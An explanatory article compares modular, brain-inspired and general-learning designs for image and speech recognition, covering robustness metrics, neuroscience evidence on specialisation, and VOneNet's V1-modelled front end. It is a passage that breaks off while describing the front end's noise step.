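# Modular and general designs for machine vision and speech recognition, and their robustness outside training conditions

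## What modular, general and robust mean

Machine vision systems recognise what an image shows, and speech recognition systems turn recorded speech into text. Almost all current systems of both kinds are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (weights) that a training procedure adjusts using examples. Designers disagree about how much structure to build in before training. Some build a system from specialised parts, often modelled on the eye, the ear or the brain. Others train one network with little task-specific structure on as much varied data as they can get.

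Snow makes a simple test case. ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015 that researchers usually train on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. On ordinary test photographs it picks the wrong class 23.9% of the time, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who then added computer-generated snow to the same photographs at five strengths. At the heaviest strength, Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, measured an accuracy of 16.89%. A network that gets three photographs in four right has dropped to about one in six, and the objects are the same as before. (Newer networks do a good deal better in snow.)

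In the second paper, Mummadi and colleagues used the snowy photographs, without their labels, to readjust the numbers that rescale signals between the network's layers, and accuracy rose to about 57%. That suggests the network still held most of what it needed to recognise these objects, and that the snow had pushed its internal signals out of their usual range. A specialised part built to discount snow might have prevented this, as might training on photographs from many more kinds of weather, camera and place. The general question is whether built-in specialised parts or broader learning helps more when conditions change.

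### Four contrasts

The question is harder to answer than it looks, because "specialised parts" and "broader learning" each bundle several properties that can come apart.

A module is a part of a system that does one job and exchanges only limited information with the other parts. A speech translator is modular if one model transcribes the speech and a second model translates the transcript without receiving the sound. ResNet-50 has 50 layers but no modules in this sense, because its designers didn't give any layer a job of its own and training adjusts all the layers together to improve one final score.

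A system is brain-inspired if it copies a structure, computation or course of development found in animals or people. This is separate from modularity. Software engineers split systems into parts for reasons unrelated to brains, and a researcher can make an undivided network brain-inspired by training it on images that start blurry and grow sharper, as an infant's sight does.

Systems also differ in the range of tasks they do. A narrow system does one task or handles one kind of input, whether or not it is modular. Developers train general pretrained models on very large and varied data, then put them to many uses.

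The last contrast is between what a designer fixes by hand and what the system learns in training. Every system has both. Even a network with few assumptions has some inductive bias, which is anything in its design that makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A general learner is a network with little inductive bias built in for its particular task, so it gets its abilities mainly from data.

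ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is undivided and almost wholly learned, like the general designs, but its only task is to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 classes. Its failure in snow is therefore poor evidence against general pretrained models, and no evidence that modules would have helped. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) describes VOneNets as hybrids. Their hand-built front end, the first processing stage, simulates the brain's primary visual cortex with fixed weights, and its output goes to an ordinary network that learns. VOneNets are as narrow in task as ResNet-50.

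The amount of training data also tends to vary with the design. General models usually have far more of it, so when one outperforms a specialised system, the design may have contributed nothing. To separate such causes, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models that differed in training objective, architecture and amount of training data, which ranged from one million images to about a billion.

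### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most machine vision relies on two types of network. Both receive an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue.

A convolutional network (CNN) passes filters over that grid, each a square of weights a few pixels wide. At every position the program multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. The new grid has high values wherever the image contains the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The next layer does the same to the grids from the first layer. Some layers also shrink the grids, so a filter deep in the network responds to a large area of the photograph. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) disputes the usual account of what the layers do, in which early layers pick up edges,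 later ones combine edges into shapes such as wheels and car windows, and the last ones combine those shapes into a car.

This design has two assumptions built in: neighbouring pixels belong together, and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

A vision transformer drops most of that. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers with a code for its position. In every layer, a step called attention updates each patch's list using a weighted mix of all the patches' lists, with weights that depend on the patches' contents. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas a CNN needs several layers to combine information from both. But a vision transformer has to learn in training much of what a CNN has from the start. The vision transformer is the more general learner,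 though the difference is one of degree, and both look quite general compared with a system that has a hand-built model of the retina.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and the conditions in which the system has to work. Data from the new conditions is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. In most of the shifts that matter here, the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input does not change, so a dog photographed in a blizzard should still be labeled a dog. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same.

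**Corruptions** degrade an image without changing what it shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. These are kinds of noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of the test set. At the highest severity, Mummadi and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy as 58.93% under changed brightness and 2.44% under Gaussian noise. In speech, the equivalents are street noise, background chatter and wind.

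**Changes of style or viewpoint** leave the image clean but unfamiliar. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Other tests show objects in odd poses or unusual scenes.

**New combinations of familiar factors** are a subtler kind of shift. Suppose every red mug in the training photographs faces the camera and every blue mug is seen from above. A blue mug that faces the camera is then new, although blue, mugs and that angle are all common in the training photographs. A system that handles colour and viewpoint separately should in principle cope with it, so people who favour modules care particularly about this kind of shift.

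**Adversarial attacks** are small changes to an input, computed to make a system fail. One common limit in experiments allows each colour value in an image to change by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which changes raise its error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the system's outputs and must either query it many times or compute the attack on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. Black-box attacks alone are an easier test for a defence, which may pass by merely hiding the information an attacker needs.

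Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference between corruptions and attacks into formulas. Corruption robustness is an average, the expected value over corruptions c of the probability that the classifier f still gives the right label:

E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is a worst case, the lowest such probability over all changes δ smaller than some budget b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

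A system can be robust to one kind of change and not to another, so a claim of robustness needs to specify the change. Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly a network's training had prepared it for adversarial attacks, the worse it coped with random degradations of the image, and that rotating the image by 90 degrees cut such networks' accuracy by 50%. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic changes, made by editing existing images, often gave little or no robustness to shifts between sets of unedited photographs.

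### How researchers measure robustness

**Mean corruption error** is the score for ImageNet-C. For a network f and a corruption c, add up the error rates E at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick:

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions from outweighing easy ones. Lower scores are better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, while ResNet-50 scores 78 on snow and 76.7 overall.

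ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in snow, but it also makes fewer on clean photographs (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), and the mCE does not separate robustness from overall accuracy. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before dividing, so that only the deterioration counted, robustness appeared to have declined somewhat from AlexNet to ResNet.

**Effective robustness** deals with this problem more carefully. Taori and colleagues ask the reader to compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher after the shift, yet it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. To decide how much loss is normal, they took 78 standard ImageNet models, none with any special technique for robustness, plotted each model's accuracy under the shift against its ordinary accuracy,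 and fitted a line (on a scale that stretches the values near 0% and 100%). The line gives the expected accuracy β for any ordinary accuracy, and effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

ρ(f) = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

If the line predicted 70% for the first model and 78% for the second, their effective robustness would be +5 and −2 points. The line fits very closely on some shifts. For ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly.

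A high ρ alone does not show that a technique is useful. Networks trained against adversarial attacks had an average ρ of +6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the plain network. Their accuracy fell little because it was lower to begin with. Taori and colleagues therefore report the change in accuracy on the shifted test alongside ρ, and a useful technique should improve both.

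**Shape bias** measures what a system goes by. In their 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, for instance a cat with elephant skin, and counted how often people and networks answered with the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The same architecture reached 81% after training on photographs whose textures the researchers had replaced with the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The preference therefore came from the data at least as much as from the design.

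Later papers have criticized this measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the formula ignores answers that follow neither cue, so a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. This matters in practice because, when they let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all 1,000 classes, the networks named the shape in only 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture also fills the background of the pictures and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. They removed one cue at a time instead. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, and 28% when they cut the picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept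 76% after the same shuffle.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Burgert and colleagues count a small contour, such as the edge of an eye, as "local shape", but the same contour can survive inside a "texture" in the older experiment. In both experiments, CNNs depended more on small-scale detail than people did. Shape bias describes what a system does when cues conflict, and it is worth reporting alongside the raw accuracies, but it does not measure robustness.

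**Error consistency** compares mistakes item by item. Two systems with equal accuracy may fail on quite different pictures, which would suggest that they work differently. Raw agreement is a poor guide, since two observers who are nearly always right will nearly always agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. If observers i and j have accuracies p_i and p_j, and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on a share of items equal to

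c_exp = p_i × p_j + (1 − p_i) × (1 − p_j)

With c_obs for the agreement actually observed, error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic borrowed from research on how far human raters agree:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

A value of 1 means the two err on exactly the same items, 0 means their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

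Suppose two observers have accuracies of 80% and 90%. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they agree on 80% of items, κ = 0.06 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.23. In a test of 100 pictures, they would both be wrong on five, compared with two expected by chance. κ is sensitive to small changes in this count. If they were both wrong on one more picture, with accuracies unchanged, agreement would rise to 82% and κ to 0.31. These two observers could never reach a κ of 1. Even if the less accurate one also misclassified every picture that the better one misclassified, they would agree on 90% of pictures, and κ would be about 0.62.

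Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that both problems affect published results. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference reported between people and machines, and many comparisons pair a person with a network of very different accuracy. Their recalculation still supports the broad finding that networks make different errors from people, but many of the differences between vision models are too small to trust. The broad finding has some relevance to brain-inspired design, because CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled by its builders on the brain's pathway for object recognition, made errors much like those of a plain ResNet-50 when Geirhos and colleagues tested it.

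**Word error rate** (WER) is the usual score in speech recognition. A program aligns the system's transcript with what the speaker really said, using as few corrections as possible, and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. With N for the number of words spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

If someone says "turn the kitchen light off" and the transcript reads "turn kitchen lights off now", the transcript has one deletion, one substitution and one insertion against five spoken words, so the WER is 60%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. All words count equally, so writing "lights" for "light" adds as much to the WER as writing "on" for "off". A low WER in a noisy room, like a low error rate in snow, may come from a recogniser that is more accurate in all conditions but no more resistant to noise than its rivals.

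### Out of distribution relative to what?

Whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-C is an OOD test for a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs, and its creators asked researchers not to train on its corruptions. Training sets gathered from the web already contain snow, blur and compression damage, so the test is only partly OOD for models trained on them, as Li and colleagues argue. Even a network trained only on ImageNet photographs can gain an advantage if its designers distort those photographs during training in ways that resemble the test's corruptions.

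This relativity also affects the measures of robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports training CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, on different splits of the data. The models' effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions changed with the split, but it barely changed on natural images.

How robust a model appears depends just as much on the choice of "ordinary" test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large collection of photographs from the web. The YFCC models appear more robust when ImageNet is the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models do when the ordinary test comes from YFCC. This happens because a model has lower ordinary accuracy on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The line then predicts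 a lower accuracy under shift, which the model can exceed more easily.

Comparisons with people involve the same uncertainty, because nobody can list everything an adult has seen, though most adults have seen snow. When a developer keeps the training data private, outsiders can measure the model's accuracy in snow but cannot tell how much of it comes from generalisation and how much from training on snowy images.

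## What brains suggest about specialised and general perception

Most adults can recognise a dog in a snowstorm, and their brains have both specialised regions and a large capacity to learn. Designers of modular systems cite the regions, designers of general learners cite the learning, and both are citing real findings. But most of these findings concern how brains divide up their work and how that division develops, and few come from tests of recognition in unfamiliar conditions.

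### Specialised parts in the eye, ear and cortex

Visual processing starts in the retina. More than 100 million light-sensitive cells there send signals to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. A typical ganglion cell compares the light at one small spot with the light in the ring around it, so it responds strongly to a bright dot or an edge and only weakly to even light. Much of the difference between a sunny street and a dim room therefore disappears before the signal reaches the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

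The signal's first stop in the cortex is the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that many cells there respond only to edges at a particular angle. The cells they called simple need the edge in one exact position, while complex cells accept it anywhere in a small area. (VOneNets have a hand-built copy of this stage.)

Beyond V1, visual processing splits into two streams. The ventral stream runs along the underside of the brain and supports recognition. The dorsal stream runs upwards and supports locating things and acting on them. Some of the best evidence comes from D.F., a patient with carbon monoxide damage to her ventral stream. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner found that she couldn't report the tilt of a slot in front of her, yet she turned a card to the correct angle when they asked her to post it through.

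The fusiform face area, a patch of the ventral stream, responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Damage in this part of the brain can leave someone unable to recognise relatives but still able to name a chair or a cup, and a few patients have the opposite problem. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes several networks, each trained only to match the responses of a different brain area. The network fitted to the face area was better than the others at telling one face from another, and it also beat a network trained on a task. The area's responses therefore seem to carry enough detail to identify a face as well as detect one.

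The cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, mechanically separates sound by frequency. It contains a membrane that is narrow and stiff at one end and wide and floppy at the other. High frequencies shake the stiff end most and low frequencies the floppy end, so each nerve fibre responds mainly to a narrow band of frequencies. Many speech recognisers start with a bank of filters that separates sound in a similar way.

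It is less clear whether speech and music have separate machinery further on. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, played 165 everyday sounds to people in a brain scanner. A scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and each voxel mixes the activity of a great many cells. The researchers therefore modelled the response of voxel v to sound s as a weighted sum of a few response profiles c that all the voxels share:

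r_v(s) ≈ w_v1 × c_1(s) + w_v2 × c_2(s) + … + w_vK × c_K(s)

One of the resulting profiles was highly selective for speech and another for music, and they were concentrated in different places outside primary auditory cortex. But Norman-Haignere and colleagues acknowledge that the music selectivity was weak in the raw voxels, so the evidence for it relies on the decomposition. Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022), in *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, later found both populations again in recordings from electrodes inside the brain, along with a third that responded to singing.

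Other electrode recordings found less specialisation. Te Rietmolen, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks*, recorded from 18 epilepsy patients who listened to ten minutes of natural speech and ten minutes of music. At about 70% of the sites that responded, responses to the two did not differ significantly. Up to 8% of all sites were selective for speech or music within a single frequency band of brain activity, but only about 2% were selective across all bands. No anatomical region was consistently selective. The two sets of results can both be right because, as te Rietmolen and colleagues suggest, a small population of music-selective cells may sit inside a region that responds to both kinds of sound. Any division probably comes late in processing, since Shan, Cappelloni and Maddox (2024), in *Subcortical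 responses to music and speech are alike while cortical responses diverge*, place the difference in the cortex rather than in earlier stages.

### Fodor's criteria

A brain region that responds mostly to faces is specialised, but it isn't necessarily a module. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic criteria for modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A Fodorian module handles one kind of input, works fast, runs involuntarily and produces a fairly simple output, while its intermediate steps stay hidden from the rest of the mind. It also has a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a regular timetable.

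Fodor considered informational encapsulation the most important criterion for a module, meaning that a module can't draw on what the rest of the mind knows. His standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Someone who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer. He thought that perception and language are modular but that general reasoning, which can draw on anything a person believes, is not.

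Brain scans and patients with localised damage provide good evidence for several of these criteria, but much weaker evidence for encapsulation. V1 receives many fibres from later visual areas as well as input from the eye. In hearing, people often report a complete word when an experimenter replaces one of its sounds with a cough, so their knowledge of words somehow fills the gap. Fodor replied that vocabulary may be part of the language module, in which case this knowledge doesn't come from outside the module. His reply is coherent, but it makes encapsulation hard to test unless someone first establishes where the module's boundary lies.

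Encapsulation could make perception more or less robust in unfamiliar conditions, depending on how reliable the information from outside the module is. An encapsulated face recogniser can't be misled by a wrong expectation about who is in the room, but it also can't use a correct one to help identify a face half hidden by snow. A system whose parts exchange information freely can benefit from such expectations, but wrong ones can mislead it.

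### Evidence for general learning

Experiments on ferrets provide striking evidence for a general-purpose cortex. In newborn animals, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT removed the normal input to the relay station that feeds auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the vacant space, so auditory cortex received visual signals throughout development. In 2000 the group reported that its cells had become selective for the angle of edges and formed a map like the one in V1, though less orderly. The ferrets could also see through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than normal. When a light appeared where only that pathway could process it, they responded as they had learned to respond to lights.

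In people who have been blind since early life, visual cortex responds to touch and sound. It becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors, whereas the same pulses don't impair touch in sighted people. In blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, visual cortex responds to the echoes. But the same patch of the ventral stream responds to print in sighted readers and to Braille in blind readers, which suggests that existing connections to language areas help determine what a region learns.

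The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed an explanation for this kind of flexibility in 1978, suggesting that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit and that visual, auditory and motor areas differ mainly in what they connect to. The design of Monty, an object-recognition system, is based on this idea. The cortical circuit does look broadly similar from place to place, but V1 has an unusually thick input layer and motor cortex has very large output cells. Even areas with similar anatomy may compute differently, since small differences in wiring or learning rules could matter a great deal.

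In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith offered a way to accept both bodies of evidence by arguing that modules form during development. A newborn starts with mild biases, such as a tendency to look at face-like patterns. These biases determine what the infant sees a lot of, and over years of practice a brain region that happened to suit the job becomes dedicated to it. On this view, a specialised region in an adult doesn't prove that the region was specialised at birth. In 2017, Margaret Livingstone's group at Harvard tested a version of this idea by raising monkeys without letting them see faces. The monkeys did not develop the usual face-selective patches, though they did develop patches selective for hands.

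### Cannell's universal learning machine

In June 2015 Jacob Cannell, a programmer who later founded an AI computing company, published an essay called "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine", which takes a near-extreme position in favour of learning. Cannell contrasts two hypotheses. According to evolved modularity, natural selection built most of the mind's algorithms, and learning only tunes them. According to universal learning, the brain learns all its significant algorithms, and only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate.

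Cannell relies on the rewired ferrets, blind people who echolocate, and the size of the genome. A worm's genes can specify each connection among a few hundred neurons. Human V1 alone has around 200 million neurons, and the genome can hold few instructions for it, so Cannell concludes that evolution must specify large areas with a simple repeating plan and leave the rest to experience. He also cites deep learning, which in 2015 was beginning to win most benchmarks with simple learning rules and little built-in knowledge.

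In the comments, one reader asked why the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everybody, and even across species, when an artificial network assigns its units differently each time it is retrained from a new random start. Cannell replied that location could explain much of this. He said that visual cortex becomes visual because visual input arrives there, and that the best place for a function is wherever the wiring is shortest. The same reader pointed out that a foal can walk and follow its mother within hours of birth. Cannell attributed that to innate circuits in the brainstem and said that species differ in how much they rely on them.

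A stronger objection is that the rewiring experiments all swap one kind of sensory input for another, so they might only show that sensory areas are interchangeable with each other. When asked whether anyone had turned motor cortex into sensory cortex, Cannell vaguely remembered something like it but gave no specific case. Another reader thought the evidence refuted only a "fundamentalist" version of evolved modularity and was compatible with a plastic brain that has strong genetic biases. Cannell had already allowed for some innate structure, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the brain's structure is innate.

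*A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary post from Cannell's company Vast, treats the progress of data-driven AI since 2015 as vindication. The company is hardly an independent judge, and although the progress shows that general learning is enough for many tasks in machines, it doesn't show how brains do them. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes takes a position between the two hypotheses. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a subsystem that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that sets the goals and rewards for that learning. On this account, the learning subsystem does most of the recognising, but the hardwired one determines what it learns.

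### Specialisation in trained networks

Researchers can train a neural network with very little innate structure, which is impossible with a child, and then look for specialised parts. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) did this for faces in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They trained one CNN to identify individual faces and another of the same design to classify objects. Each did poorly on the other's task, so the features that suit faces differ from those that suit objects. They then trained a third network on both tasks at once, with every layer available to both, and it performed about as well as the two separate networks.

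To find out how this third network handled both tasks, the researchers ranked the filters in a layer by how much each contributed to one task, silenced the most important ones and measured the damage to both tasks. In the early layers, this impaired both. In the later layers, silencing the filters that mattered for faces mostly spared object recognition, and vice versa. Training had produced a division that resembles the one in the ventral stream. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network" (*An optimized solution for face recognition*). When Dobs and colleagues tried other categories, they found the same kind of segregation to varying degrees.

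However, the researchers introduced one face-specific influence by training the network to tell faces apart. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network that learned without category labels but still developed units that responded mainly to faces. The more strongly such units had responded to a category, the more silencing them impaired the network's recognition of it (a correlation of −0.61). Silencing the face units in the first five layers also sharply reduced the response to faces in the sixth, so these units form a kind of pathway through the network. This network is stronger evidence that specialisation can come from image statistics alone.

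Neither network contains modules in the sense used here. The filters specialised in faces or objects without being designed to, but all of them can receive signals from every filter in the layer before. The design therefore does not restrict the exchange of information between the two groups, which is the property that is supposed to contain failures. The lesions show which task each filter serves, but they do not test how well the network performs in snow.

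In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) trained a network with separate pathways for speech and music. They built the split in and chose its position based on performance, though the experiment is usually summarised as the network splitting by itself. The network received two-second clips mixed with background noise, each converted to a cochleagram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time that imitates the output of the cochlea. It either identified which of 587 words was in the middle of a speech clip or assigned a music clip to one of 41 genres.

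Kell and colleagues first trained nearly 200 architectures on a speech task and a music task separately, and the same 12-layer architecture did best on both. They then made seven versions of it that shared different numbers of early layers before splitting into a speech branch and a music branch. The fully separate version did better than one shared almost to the end, though it had nearly twice as many weights. Versions that shared only a few early layers did almost as well as the fully separate one. The researchers chose the version that shared the most layers without a significant loss in performance, with seven shared layers followed by five for each task. The experiment suggests that some late separation is useful when weights are limited. Because all the candidates had branches, it can't show that separation would emerge in a network without branches.

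The chosen network was about as accurate as human listeners, and the kinds and levels of noise that made words hard for people also made them hard for the network (r² = 0.92). This is some evidence of human-like robustness, but the network had trained on millions of clips with real-world noise mixed in, so noise was a familiar condition.

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, tested how far the match with the brain depends on this design. They compared nine public audio models and ten of their own with brain scans of people listening to natural sounds. Models trained on speech in noise predicted the brain's responses better than models trained on speech in quiet. The networks with the best overall predictions were trained to recognise words, speakers and background sounds together. They had one shared body,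 with no separate branches before the three output layers. Some state-of-the-art systems made substantially worse predictions. The match with the auditory cortex therefore depended a good deal on the training tasks and sounds, and did not require built-in branches.

### From no free lunch to modules

A more abstract argument for modules starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. For learning from examples, he showed that all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs outside the training set if their results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs.

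Suppose, for example, that the world contains ten pictures, each of which is either "dog" or "not dog", and a learner has seen the labels of eight. There are four possible ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. Any algorithm therefore averages 50%, the same as a coin toss. To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias towards labellings that are common in the world it faces.

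Salatiello takes this further in a February 2026 review, *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. Salatiello argues that no bias works for every problem, so good biases have to be specific to problems, and researchers should therefore build problem-specific modules rather than monolithic architectures.

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour modular systems, which average 50% over all possible labellings like every other learning algorithm. It shows that some bias is necessary, but not which one. It also leaves open how wide a class of problems one bias can serve, because real problems are a tiny and highly regular subset of the possible ones. The audio experiments suggest that the class can be quite wide. In Kell's search, the same architecture was best for words and for musical genres. Tuckute and colleagues gave cochleagrams as input to ResNet-50, an architecture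 that engineers had developed for photographs, and on the training tasks it outperformed a smaller architecture found by a search on sound. The cochleagram was itself a hand-built bias towards hearing, however, so the system was not fully general. Pretraining can also supply a bias, since a network that has already learned from millions of varied images will favour some solutions to a new problem over others.

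Salatiello's idea of information factorization is a better argument. If each module receives only the information relevant to its task, changes in everything else can't affect its output. For example, a module that receives only outlines gives the same output when an object is repainted. More formally, let P select a module's input from the full input x, so that the module computes m(P(x)). Any change δ with P(x + δ) = P(x) then leaves the module's output unchanged.

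A designer can have this guarantee without any training data on paint, but its value depends on choosing P well. Snow breaks up outlines, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a blizzard, and the module couldn't recover any discarded colour information that would have helped. A general learner can become similarly insensitive to colour by training on objects in many colours, but it has no guarantee for colours outside that range. The case for modules is therefore strongest where a designer knows in advance which changes will be irrelevant.

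It is unclear how much brains add to the case for modular designs, because they may have modules for reasons that don't apply to software. Salatiello's review covers simulations in which penalising connections was enough to make networks modular, even in a constant environment. Brains have a physical reason to limit connections, since long nerve fibres take up space and use energy. Salatiello also counts the stacked layers of an ordinary deep network as modular. By that definition ResNet-50 is already modular, so the review's broad claim that modularity is everywhere does little to help choose between the designs compared here.

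### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for the other side is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Sutton claims that in 70 years of AI research, search and learning, which are general methods that can use increasing computation, have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He allows that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies its designers, but says that its benefits level off and it then holds progress back.

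Two of his examples are speech and vision. In the 1970s, speech recognisers based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did more computation. Vision researchers once searched images for edges or cylinders, and later for hand-designed features. Deep networks then replaced these methods, using little more than convolution. This history is hard to dispute, although convolution is also an inductive bias.

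Sutton's essay contains no argument about robustness. His evidence is about which method ended up performing best on a task, and the rules never change in chess and Go, his other main examples. A method could be the most accurate on ordinary photographs and still lose as much accuracy as its rivals when it snows. Taori and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a more accurate network to be more accurate in snow too, but no reason to expect it to have greater effective robustness.

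Sutton's lesson applies to robustness indirectly, through data. With more computation, developers can train on far more varied images and recordings, which leaves fewer conditions outside the training distribution. That may be enough for a system that will meet mostly common kinds of weather and noise. It helps less with conditions that are rare in every dataset, and Sutton's claim about what works "in the end" is of little use to someone who has to build a recogniser now with a fixed amount of data.

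Sutton's lesson also doesn't count against modules as such. He objects to people building their own understanding of a domain into a system, and recommends methods that discover structure instead. Kell and colleagues came up with the idea of branches themselves, but they used a large search to choose the architecture and trained seven networks to decide where to branch, and so how much specialisation to keep.

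## Front ends modelled on the retina and visual cortex

Vision researchers at MIT, and later in Lisbon, copied the first stage of their image classifiers from measurements of the monkey visual system instead of searching for a design. They froze this stage, so training could change only the layers after it. Most of this work appeared between 2019 and 2024 and used networks trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets, so it is not a guide to the largest current models. But each network has a close counterpart without the brain-inspired stage, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of whether that stage makes a recogniser more robust.

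### An image's path through VOneNet

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first block of an ordinary CNN with the VOneBlock, a fixed model of V1. The VOneBlock treats a 224-by-224-pixel image as covering 8 degrees of the visual field, a little less than the width of a fist at arm's length.

The photograph first meets a bank of 512 filters. Each is a Gabor function, a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

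g(x, y) = exp( −x′² / 2σ_x² − y′² / 2σ_y² ) × cos( 2πf x′ + φ )

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel's coordinates after rotation by the angle θ, so x′ runs across the stripes and y′ along them. The exponential makes the patch fade, and σ_x and σ_y set its width and length. The cosine produces f stripes per degree, and φ slides them sideways. Neuroscientists have long used this function because it fits the simple cells of V1 reasonably well. Dapello and colleagues drew the angles, stripe frequencies and sizes at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkeys. Each filter works on only one of the three colour channels.

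Half the filters then behave like simple cells and half like complex cells. If a is a filter's output at some position, the two responses are

simple = max(0, a)

complex = √(a² + b²), up to a constant

where b is the output of a second copy of the filter whose stripes sit a quarter of a cycle to one side. When one of the dog's whiskers moves slightly, a may fall, but b rises to make up for it, and the complex response hardly changes.

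The last step adds noise. A real neuron produces a different number of electrical spikes each time the same image appears, and in V1 the variance of that number is roughly equal to its mean. The VOneBlock rescales its responses to an average of 0.324 spikes, the typical count for V1 cells in 25 milliseconds, and then adds a random amount to each response r:

output = r + √r × ε

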